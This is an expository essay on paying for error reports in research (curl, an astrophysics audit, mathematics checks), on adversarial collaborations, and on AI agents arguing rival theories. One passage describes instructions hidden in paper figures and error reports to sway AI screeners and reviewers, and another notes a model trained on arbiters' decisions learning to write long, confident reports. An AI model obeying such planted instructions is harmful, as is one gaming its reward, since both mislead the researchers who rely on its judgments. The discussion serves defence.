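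curl went on accepting reports without paying for them. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026 and that the share of reports confirmed has recovered to about 15 or 16%. Ending payments may have helped, but AI tools also improved during those months, and the two effects are hard to separate. The number of reports didn't fall. curl closed to vulnerability reports for all of July to give its maintainers a rest. In one week in October about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is about 20 times the rate of a year earlier. People evidently file reports for reasons other than money, so an organiser cannot count on a lower payout to reduce the arbiter's work.

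Better reports can also take longer to judge. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but if a report is technically correct, someone has to work out whether an attacker could use the flaw. If the arbiter in the model needed four hours for each report instead of two, the organiser would need a precision of 40% to break even.

On 26 October curl began handling reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. It keeps only more serious reports private. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions over the past few years fell below the "high" grade. A research bounty could similarly put minor errors on a public list and reserve its arbiter for those that might change a conclusion.

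An experiment the next month showed how much depends on the definition of an error. curl had signed up for a service in which Anthropic scans open-source software for security flaws. It received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email, one graded medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
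- three were not bugs;
- one was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability that it warned about.

A bounty for any real problem would have paid for 41 of the scanner's reports (91%), but a bounty only for vulnerabilities would have paid for five (11%). The second figure slightly understates the scanner's precision, because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. After judging the reports, the maintainers also had to do most of the repairs, and 11 of the problems remained unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

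For decades, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has rewarded readers who find mistakes in his books. According to Newsroom America, he has temporarily stopped accepting reports because language models let readers produce them faster than he can check them.

### Handmer's 872 errors

In November 2026 the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find nearly 1,000 major errors in astrophysics papers, most of them still uncorrected. He said he had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000, but Durrett (2026) points out in *In defense of astrophysics* that far fewer were read closely. The audit screened 50,269 papers for warning signs such as chatbot phrases, text shared with other papers and retractions, and found very little. It then examined the 200 most-cited papers in detail and another 459 in a second pass. All 872 listed errors come from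 those 659 papers.

Durrett is a computer scientist who works with astronomers. His colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few entries about papers he knew. The first on the list was about a 2015 study of how the chemical composition of galaxies relates to their mass. The audit alleged that the study's simulations matched observations over time only because it mixed different ways of calibrating the observations. Torrey thought the claim of a match was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and it was not an error. He also thought the audit's proposed correction put too much weight on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey is an author of one of the papers that criticise the study's claim, so he had little reason to defend it.

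Durrett concludes that many of the 872 listed errors are the AI's own mistakes, and that experts could spot them quickly. This is good evidence against treating the list as 872 confirmed errors, but it doesn't establish how many are real, because Torrey examined only a few entries and chose papers he knew. Independent experts could estimate the list's precision to within about 13 percentage points by judging 60 entries drawn at random. At the model's $150 per report, this would cost $9,000, compared with about $131,000 for the whole list. Given the model's other figures, adjudicating the whole list would be worth paying for if at least 175 entries were real.

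Handmer's audit divided the burden in the same way, although it was not a bounty. He paid for the search and left astronomers who had not agreed to act as arbiters to judge the results. An organiser who publishes reports before anyone has judged them also lets false accusations damage authors' reputations.

### Five flags in mathematics

A smaller check in mathematics went much better. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. The AI reported a mistake in five papers, and he confirmed all five reports.

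One report concerned his own 2023 paper with Ramón Ruiz-Medina. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, the proof of one theorem misdescribed certain functions, but the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. Ruiz-Medina had noticed the same problem a few months before. Some of the other reports gave counterexamples to published theorems, which means the theorems are false as stated.

Five out of five is compatible with a long-run precision as low as 48% at the 95% confidence level, which is still well above the model's 20%. Castillo-Ramirez also does not know how many mistakes the AI missed, so he cannot estimate recall from his experiment.

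His reports were much cheaper to judge than Handmer's. When someone says that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in a few minutes. If that takes ten minutes, the arbiter's cost in the model drops from $150 to $12.50, and a precision below 2% is enough for the organiser. By contrast, experts could argue for a long time about whether a simulation "matches" observations.

The two also treated their results differently. Castillo-Ramirez checked each report before he mentioned it to anyone, so false alarms would have wasted his own time. A deposit gives hunters who would otherwise file every report a similar reason to check first.

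Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record of reported errors, showing which have been confirmed and which have been fixed. That would save arbiters from judging the same error twice. He also suggests that journals run an AI check at submission and ask referees to examine any concrete objections.

### Grading errors by what they change

Most errors are not worth an expert's time. *To Err Is Human* used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. One model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculations, and a second tried to remove false alarms. They found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. But only 24% of ICLR, 31% of NeurIPS and 36% of TMLR papers had a potentially substantive mistake, one that could change some results, alter their interpretation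 or seriously confuse a typical reader.

People reviewed 316 of the mistakes the checker reported and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The checker found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so papers probably contain more mistakes than it counted.

On these figures, a flat payment per error is wasteful because most of the money would go on errors that change nothing important. If the organiser paid $250 for each confirmed error and $150 to judge each report, 4.7 reports per paper at 83% precision would cost about $1,670.

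Paying by severity avoids this, but people's and models' grades don't always match. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as potentially substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, with 62 in common. The grades differed for 38 mistakes, or 14%. One cause may be that the definition depends on what could confuse a typical reader, which is a matter of opinion.

A better test is to correct the error, change nothing else and see which of the paper's conclusions still hold. The payouts below are suggestions for an organiser who values finding a major error at several thousand dollars.

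| Grade | What changes after the correction | Example | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Nothing that a reader would rely on | The text refers to the wrong equation | None |
| Minor | A number or statement, but no conclusion | The paper gives 1,240 participants instead of 1,204 | $25 |
| Moderate | A secondary conclusion, or the size of the main result by enough to affect a decision | A policy's effect falls from 15 percentage points to nine | $250 |
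| Major | The main conclusion is false or has lost its support | The effect disappears once the analysis includes regions left out by mistake | $1,000 |

The hunter should quote the sentence that the error affects and write the corrected version, so that the arbiter can compare the two instead of debating how serious the mistake feels. If the hunter cannot name a conclusion that changes, the error is at most minor.

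Some cases need a grading rule in advance. A theorem can be true even though its published proof is wrong, as seems to have happened with Castillo-Ramirez's paper. The conclusion loses its support until a short repair restores it, so "moderate" is a reasonable grade. Several minor errors may also combine to overturn a conclusion that none would overturn alone. A hunter should be able to submit them as one report and receive one grade for their combined effect.

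Larger payouts for serious errors give hunters a reason to exaggerate, so the arbiter should grade each error before seeing the hunter's grade. Hunters could still call every error major to get faster attention. The organiser might ask for a larger deposit with such claims and keep it only if the error turns out to be minor or a slip. Hunters should lose nothing for being one grade off, since even careful reviewers often disagree by that much.

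### Comparing ways to pay

An organiser can combine several of these rules.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per error | Nobody argues about grades | A slip earns as much as a false main result |
| Payment by severity | Hunters look for errors that matter | Hunters exaggerate |
| Deposit | Hunters drop weak reports | A wrong rejection costs an honest hunter money |
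| Filing limit | The arbiter's workload has a ceiling | Hunters can open more accounts |
| Runnable evidence | The arbiter needs less time per report | It does not suit omissions or questions of interpretation |
| Payment for clean reports | Checkers earn something for looking, even if they find nothing | A checker can claim the fee without looking |

**Filing limits.** A limit makes hunters file their best reports first. In the example with 1,000 suspected errors, a limit of 50 would leave the organiser with 45 real errors and five false alarms, the same as when each report cost $200. But if 20 hunters ran similar tools and each filed 50, the arbiter would again have 1,000 reports, many of them duplicates. A limit on open reports is fairer than a limit on the total, because a hunter can file again as soon as the arbiter resolves an earlier one. curl allows each contributor two open proposals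 for code changes at a time.

Duplicate reports need their own rule, since people who run the same tools will find the same errors. Paying only the first person to report an error encourages hunters to submit before checking properly. The organiser could instead split the payout among everyone who reports the error within the first week, and should return the deposit for any correct duplicate.

A script that demonstrates the error moves work from the arbiter to the hunter, as when the Society of AI Scientists' journal turned criticisms into scripts. Stenberg says that producing such a demonstration used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". If a script cut the arbiter's time from two hours to 24 minutes, judging a report would cost $30 and the organiser would break even at a precision of 4%. The arbiter has to run the script on the producer's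 original files because a hunter can invent the output, just as curl's fake report included an invented debugging session that looked like evidence. A script also doesn't establish how serious the error is. Many AI reports to curl include a working demonstration of a real bug that is not a vulnerability.

**Clean reports.** ERROR's fixed fee works because the programme chooses its reviewers and reads their reports. In an open programme, an agent could declare thousands of papers clean for almost nothing. Planting errors in some papers and penalising checkers who miss them can prevent this. Suppose one paper in five contains a planted error, and a checker earns $50 for each correct clean report. A checker who declares every paper clean without reading it would earn $40 per paper on average. A penalty of $200 for each planted error declared clean would cancel that gain. A careful checker who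 finds 80% of planted errors would still earn about $32 per paper, plus any payment for the errors found.

For an open bounty, a laboratory should probably start by paying according to severity, requiring runnable evidence wherever the type of error allows it, and limiting the number of open reports. A deposit is the most precise tool in the model, but it excludes people who cannot afford to lose the money, including many of the doctoral students with the right skills. The organiser could ask for a deposit only after a hunter has had a few reports rejected. Fees for clean reports suit checkers the laboratory appoints.

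### Paying the arbiter

Each confirmed error costs the organiser, on average, the payout, plus the adjudication cost per report divided by precision. In the model this comes to $417 at 90% precision and about $1,490 at 12%. Once hunting is cheap, adjudication can easily cost more than the payout, so it makes sense to fund adjudication before advertising payouts. A programme with $30,000 for arbiters can judge 200 reports at $150 each, and should then stop accepting new ones.

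Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as highly severe would cost about $36,000, but the scan's ratings are often wrong.

Even a precise error checker needs arbiters. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort to check papers with AI, spent between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper and was wrong about an error roughly 10% of the time, according to a report quoted by the blogger lennxa in *ai checks papers for errors*. The project's founder still named finding experts to check the alleged errors as its greatest bottleneck. The blogger considers the false alarms a small problem. In the model, they are a small problem because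 90% precision is far above 20%, but the model assumes that the organiser can always hire another arbiter for $150.

An AI screen can reduce the number of reports that people have to judge. Suppose it costs $1 per report and passes 95% of the real reports and 20% of the false ones. Of the 1,000 reports in the second row of the model's table, 291 would reach the arbiter, and 115 of those would be real. The organiser would gain about $41,600 instead of losing $59,250. But the screen may make the same mistakes as the AI model that wrote the false reports. If it passed 60% of the false reports, the arbiter would receive 642 reports and the organiser would lose about $11,000. The organiser should therefore test the screen on false reports from the tools that hunters use, as well as on real errors.

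People can also write text to manipulate an AI screener. Torres describes how the researcher Nick Brown found instructions for AI reviewers to be favourable hidden in the figures of published papers. A hunter could hide similar instructions in an error report, and a producer could hide them in a paper to have valid reports rejected.

Arbiters make mistakes too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists re-examined model answers that had been marked wrong on six benchmarks. In most of the cases they audited, the error was in the marking, the reference answer or the question, not in the model's physics. After experts corrected the reference answers and fixed or removed faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

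Wrong rejections are especially harmful when hunters pay deposits. If an arbiter rejects 30% of real errors, a hunter with a $100 deposit needs about a 41% chance of being right for filing to be worthwhile, instead of 29%. Hunters and producers should both be able to appeal to a second arbiter who has not seen the first verdict. The programme should pay arbiters by the hour or by the report, regardless of their verdict, and put lost deposits into a fund for appeals so that nobody profits from rejecting a report.

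Long reports also waste adjudicators' time. Stenberg complains that AI reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, and says a good report opens with a person's brief explanation of the problem. Bounty organizers can require a short opening paragraph that states the error, its location and the conclusion it changes, and can return any report without one unread.

### What a reward means for an agent

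Any payout goes to an agent's operator, so a bounty affects the agent only through the operator's decisions, such as how many papers to have the agent read and which of its reports to file. The operator gains and loses as the hunter does in the model. Deposits, limits and records of past precision should therefore apply to the operator rather than the agent, since an agent with a bad record can return under a new name in seconds.

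MoltJournal, the preprint server for agents set up by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, rewards reviews that satisfy an editor with publishing credits instead of money. A credit matters to an agent only if its operator has told it to publish, but credits can keep the number of papers in line with the number of reviews. For example, if every paper needed three reviews and required three credits to submit, and each adequate review earned one credit, agents could not submit papers faster than they reviewed them.

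These credits do less to improve the quality of reviews. An agent that needs credits only has to satisfy the editor, and a plausible review that misses a false main result can earn as many credits as one that catches the error. The server could hold back part of each credit until someone confirms the reviewer's criticisms, or occasionally send reviewers a paper with a planted error. MoltJournal records every submission, review and decision in a public log, so outsiders can also check how often an agent's criticisms are right.

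An operator can write the payout and deposit into an agent's instructions and tell it to report only errors above the threshold. Agents judge their own confidence poorly, so using their record is safer. If an arbiter has confirmed 60% of an agent's reports about calculations and 10% of those about interpretation, the operator can file its calculation reports and have a person check the ones about interpretation.

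Developers could go further and train a model on arbiters' decisions, rewarding it for each confirmed report, but the arbiters' mistakes would then affect its behavior too. If arbiters often accepted long, confident reports without checking the evidence, the model would learn to write more of them.

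## Running an adversarial collaboration between rival researchers

A bounty pays for errors that an arbiter can confirm, but a study can mislead even when every number in it is correct. If researchers choose a task, question or measure that happens to favour their own theory, the results may give little evidence about whether a rival theory is wrong. An adversarial collaboration lets the rival theory's supporters object to these choices before anyone runs the test.

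### The protocol

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published rules based on their own experience. The steps below combine those rules with the Adversarial Collaboration Project's requirement that each side first describe the other's position fairly.

1. Each side writes a summary of the other's view and revises it until the other side accepts it.
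2. The two sides choose an arbiter whom both trust.
3. They design a test that both consider fair and that could change their minds. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication.
4. Each side writes down what it predicts, which results would change its mind, and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter keeps these notes, because people later misremember what they agreed to.
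5. The arbiter, or a neutral laboratory, collects the data and keeps control of them.
6. Each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the first results. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will not settle the matter.
7. They publish together, whoever wins. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, at a length agreed beforehand. If one side walks out, the arbiter can publish with the other and explain what happened.

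Mellers and colleagues also recommend firm deadlines, since delay tends to cause quarrels.

### Latham, Erez and Locke

The first published adversarial collaboration in psychology appeared in 1988, according to SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from a society of work psychologists. Miriam Erez had found that people commit to a goal and perform better when they help to set it. Gary Latham had found that taking part made little difference. Each read the other's studies, and then they met with Edwin Locke as mediator to list the differences that might explain their results:

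- Latham gave people tasks that mattered, including real jobs, while Erez used exercises such as simulated scheduling.
- Latham's participants discussed goals with one supervisor or experimenter, while Erez's discussed them in groups of five or six.
- Latham's instructions were friendly and said that the goal was difficult but attainable. Erez's simply gave the score to reach.
- Half of Erez's participants had already set goals of their own before the experiment gave them new ones.
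- Erez worked in Israel, and Latham in the United States and Canada.

They designed four experiments together, and research assistants ran them. The instructions mattered most. Latham and Erez agreed that an assigned goal works as well as a jointly set one if the experimenter presents it supportively instead of just announcing it. Most of the other differences had little or no effect, or changed commitment but not performance. Some disagreement remained, so each of the three wrote a separate commentary.

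Published descriptions of experiments often leave out details like the tone of the instructions. An outsider who checked Latham's and Erez's papers could have found both free of errors and still not known why they disagreed.

### Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented adversarial collaboration as a new method in 2001. Locke then told them about the 1988 study, and they apologised to its authors in an *Erratum* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001).

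Their dispute was about a famous puzzle in which participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Many people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed this "conjunction effect" to people judging how well Linda matches a stereotype instead of working out the probability.

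Ralph Hertwig thought the effect came partly from the word "and" in questions about how many women like Linda fit a description. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone who belongs to either group. If 10 women in 100 are bank tellers, 50 are feminists and 5 are both, the answer under that reading is 55 rather than 5, so a high estimate is not a mistake. Hertwig predicted that the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the effect, while Kahneman predicted it would not.

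Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. In two of the experiments, they also estimated how many belonged to unrelated categories, such as high school teachers.

| Experiment | Unrelated categories | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
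| First, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman on Linda, but a similar story about a man called James produced no effect with any phrase. Hertwig suspected the unrelated categories and proposed an experiment without them, which came out as he had predicted. Kahneman then proposed one with five categories, and the effect returned for both Linda and James, which supported him.

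Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of the causes. Kahneman accepted that people can sometimes override the stereotype, but still thought the experiments had ruled out Hertwig's explanation of the effect. Neither had foreseen that an unrelated category would matter so much.

Agreeing on a design did not make the findings reliable. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people and left out the unrelated categories. The average estimates for Linda were 9.9 for "bank tellers", 18.8 for "and" and 19.6 for "and are". Contrary to the second experiment, the effect appeared with Hertwig's clearer phrase even without the other categories. This counts against both Hertwig's explanation and Kahneman's idea that people read the phrase more carefully when they see it alone.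 The James story again showed no effect. Chance may explain part of the difference between the studies, since the original second experiment had about 96 people in each group and the replication had more than 250.

### Income and happiness

Kahneman and Mellers worked together again on a dispute that needed no new experiment. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) looked for an explanation that fitted both results.

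The original studies had measured happiness differently. Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to a survey that asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had smiled a lot. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed adults on their phones to say how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected about 1.7 million reports. Both sides agreed that Killingsworth's measure was better.

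They suspected that happiness stops rising with income only among unhappy people. To test this, they split Killingsworth's data at $100,000, roughly the old threshold adjusted for inflation, and measured how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income below and above that point.

| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (very unhappy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
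| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th percentile | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 30th percentile | 1.33 | 1.21 |

Near the bottom of the distribution, happiness almost stopped rising once income passed $100,000. At the 30th percentile, it kept rising at about the same rate, and at the 85th it rose faster.

This suggested how each original study had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness. Their yes-or-no questions could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones, because people with high incomes already averaged 89% of the maximum score on the positive questions. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the flattening among the least happy people and the steepening among the happiest cancelled out. The whole effect is also small, with median happiness only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

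Outsiders then found problems in the analysis that the rivals had accepted. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) objects that the analysis took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. Fitting separate lines on each side also allowed happiness to jump at $100,000, which makes little sense. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data, he found only weak evidence of flattening, and none below $200,000.

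*Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* (Rohrer and Wenz, 2024) adds that the analysis did not account for other differences between people with high and low incomes, so it cannot show that money itself reduces suffering. The 15th percentile is also not a fixed group of people, since a person who earns more may move up or down the ranking. Killingsworth and colleagues stated that they were only describing associations, but their paper opens by asking whether larger incomes make people happier.

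Neither rival had much reason to question the threshold, because it let both be partly right. Killingsworth also analysed the data himself, whereas under the 2001 rules the arbiter would have controlled them. Deaton took no part, and a note in the paper warns readers not to assume he agrees with its conclusions.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium ran a much larger test of two theories about how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts the information widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is located mainly at the back of the brain.

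Supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, agreed with researchers who favoured neither on predictions and on what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data without the theories' supporters, as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports.

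The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The teams scanned 120 participants with fMRI, which locates brain activity precisely but tracks it slowly, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks rapid changes in activity from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For the fMRI and MEG data, the teams tuned their analyses on a third of the participants and tested the predictions on the rest.

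| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what someone sees? | The back of the brain, and adding the front does not help | The front also carries the picture's category and orientation | The back carried both. The front carried category, but orientation weakly at most |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, but information about orientation did not. The front responded only when the picture appeared |
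| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Areas at the back with the front, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory |

GNWT's most serious failure concerned the picture's disappearance. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pair of responses. Ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the analysis could detect the pattern. IIT's main failure was the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. That evidence is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

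After the planned measure of synchronisation supported neither theory, the neutral teams tried another. This second measure showed, in the electrode data, the brief link with the front of the brain that GNWT predicts. Readers could tell that this result came from a second attempt only because the plan was on record.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and gave each side space to interpret the results. GNWT's supporters have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. In September 2023, after the consortium had presented its first results but before the full paper appeared, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, partly because they thought the experiments had not tested its core ideas. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity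 occurs, and that its mathematical or computational core is difficult to test directly. Either side can therefore revise its claim about where the activity occurs and keep the rest of its theory.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes more planned experiments, on monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record single neurons more widely than in people.

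### What participants say

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 87 people from 18 projects about their experience. Twenty-nine people, from 13 of the projects, replied.

The most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, not a clear winner. About ten of the 29 said they or their rivals had changed their beliefs, seven said nobody had, and twelve said it was complicated. Nobody reported that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their rivals had not changed their minds enough.

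Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long. When asked about personal conflict, they most often said there had been none. Most thought the research was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Of the 27 who would do it again, nine had reservations. Arbiters helped to limit conflict by pausing heated meetings or emailing each side separately to negotiate. One arbiter kept herself blind to which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results.

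These answers probably make the method look better than it is. All 29 came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to one, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Participants also judged the quality of their own work. The survey is useful for learning how successful collaborations run, but it cannot show how often collaborations fail.

### Finding slanted tests

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the survey, are among the method's main advocates. They argue that other reforms, such as publishing plans and data in advance, make research more open but still let researchers design tests that suit their own theories. Two groups may also use the same word for different things and argue for years without noticing. When rivals have to agree on every choice, each side must justify decisions that its own colleagues would take for granted. Clark and Tetlock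 expect the extra work at the start to save time in peer review and in arguments after publication.

The cases support using adversarial collaboration to catch slanted tests. Latham's friendly instructions, the unrelated categories in the Linda experiments and the yes-or-no happiness questions all affected the results without making any sentence in a paper false, so a bounty hunter would have had nothing to report. A red team might have questioned these choices, but only if a member knew how another laboratory's methods differed, whereas a rival already knows this and has a reason to raise it.

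Such slants may be unintentional. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman explains that researchers choose experiments by intuition and tend to pick those likely to support their view. In all three of his collaborations that involved new experiments, both sides made predictions that failed. He was disappointed at first, but came to think this was a good result because each side had exposed weaknesses the other would not have looked for.

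A red team with no stake in the dispute should check the joint analysis before publication, because rivals can share a mistaken assumption, as with the $100,000 threshold.

### Objections

**Rivals seldom change their minds.** Kahneman learned this from experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They would agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, but within minutes of getting that result, she would find a good reason why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory. It is much easier to work out how a theory could survive a particular result after the result is known than before.

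Rivals have good reason to write down how they would interpret the results, as well as what they predict, before the results are in, though this will not force anybody to concede. Kahneman thought that adversarial collaboration could work anyway, because other scientists can see whether a theory's supporters are improving it or making excuses. Someone who needs to decide between two theories should therefore read the predictions and results before the rivals' discussions.

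**Negotiation can weaken the test.** Each side wants a test that its theory is unlikely to fail. Suppose a result has a 90% chance of occurring if theory A is right and a 20% chance if theory B is right. An observer who initially thought the two theories equally likely should give A a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, after seeing the result. If B's supporters negotiate a vaguer prediction, so that the result has an 80% chance if B is right, the same observer should give A only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

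The Cogitate test shows some of this danger. Ferrante and colleagues describe their standard as lenient. IIT's prediction about lasting activity failed for orientation, but it still passed because it only had to hold for one feature of the picture. But a theory's supporters have more trouble explaining away a failure on a lenient test. An arbiter can ask each side to estimate the chance of every possible result before the study begins, and send the design back if the two sets of estimates are too similar.

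**Adversarial collaborations can be expensive and slow.** Kahneman said the Templeton Foundation was spending $20 million on five collaborations about consciousness, an average of $4 million each. That average is about 14 times ERROR's entire budget for 100 reviews. Even projects that need no expensive equipment can take years. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein took six or seven years to write a joint paper on when to trust experts' intuition, partly because colleagues on both sides objected to their working together.

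Isch and colleagues recommend the method only for selected disputes. It suits cases in which the two sides predict clearly different results and an important decision depends on who is right. Rivals can start with fewer resources by reanalysing existing data, as Killingsworth and Kahneman did. People who suspect that their theory is weak may refuse to take part. In that case, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting the theory's less prominent supporters. A laboratory could also try assigning the missing side's position to an AI agent.

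## Assigning rival hypotheses to language-model agents

If a theory's supporters refuse to join an adversarial collaboration, or nobody has time for one, a laboratory can assign the rival explanations to AI agents. Each agent looks for a test that its own explanation should pass and the rival should fail. This collaboration ends in a new test whose result neither side controls, whereas in AI debate two models argue and a judge decides which is right from existing evidence.

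### What changes when the rivals are agents

An agent has no pride to protect when its theory fails, and it works fast. In one experiment described below, an agent analysed a dataset in about 15 minutes for $1.68, whereas human rivals can take years to finish a joint paper. A laboratory can repeat the exercise dozens of times, and can have another copy of the same model argue the opposite side with no memory of the first argument.

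An agent may argue less well for a side it would not have chosen. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their opinions on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had them argue both sides with another model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own opinion. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it, so some of this advantage may have come from the judge sharing the debaters' opinions. Either way, an explanation can lose because the models already doubted it. A laboratory should ask each model for its opinion before assigning sides.

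Human rivals also know details that papers often leave out, such as the tone of Latham's instructions. An agent has only its training text and the files it receives. A laboratory can supply some of these details by giving each agent the notes and records of failed experiments from the researchers whose theory it defends.

Two copies of one model also tend to overlook the same arguments, and two different models may both miss an explanation that is rare in their training text.

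### AutoCog's rival theories of choice

The closest working example of a collaboration between agents is the AutoCog system, which Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. AutoCog studies how people choose between two products that experts of differing reliability have rated. For example, people might follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other, or weight every rating by the expert's reliability. AutoCog writes each theory as a program that simulates people's choices, then repeats five steps.

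1. Two agents each propose an experiment that their own theory should win, and a way to measure the advantage.
2. Software simulates both theories on each experiment. It accepts the experiment if 25 participants would be enough to tell the theories apart. If several attempts fail, it uses the last one anyway.
3. For each experiment, 25 people make the choices online, for $0.80 each.
4. An arbiter agent compares both theories with the results of every experiment so far, including those that the rival proposed.
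5. Another agent revises or replaces the weaker theory.

Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated choices, so that they knew the true strategy. Starting from two wrong theories, it found theories that predicted the choices almost as well as the true one, as long as the choices contained no random noise. It needed 20 cycles instead of five to get close to unusual strategies, such as relying on a single expert.

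They then ran it twice with people, using ten experiments and 250 participants each time. Paying the participants cost only about $200 per run. In one run, the agents dropped both starting theories within two cycles. They arrived at the idea that an extra point matters more at the bottom of the rating scale than at the top.

Jagadish and colleagues published their predictions and then tested this idea on new participants. When one product was a point better at the low end of the scale and the other was a point better at the high end, people chose the product with the low-end advantage 58.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 62.1%). A theory that treats all points equally predicts 50%. The idea also implies that a whole pattern of ratings influences people less when every rating is higher. The evidence for that was weaker, as the difference was 2.9 percentage points (interval −0.3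 to 6.1).

AutoCog shows that agents with assigned theories can design tests that reveal something new about people. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played every role, so the advocates and the arbiter could have shared a bias, but the participants' choices limited how much a bias could affect the results. Few disputes are this easy to test with new experiments. For example, nobody can run ten new experiments on county electricity prices for $200.

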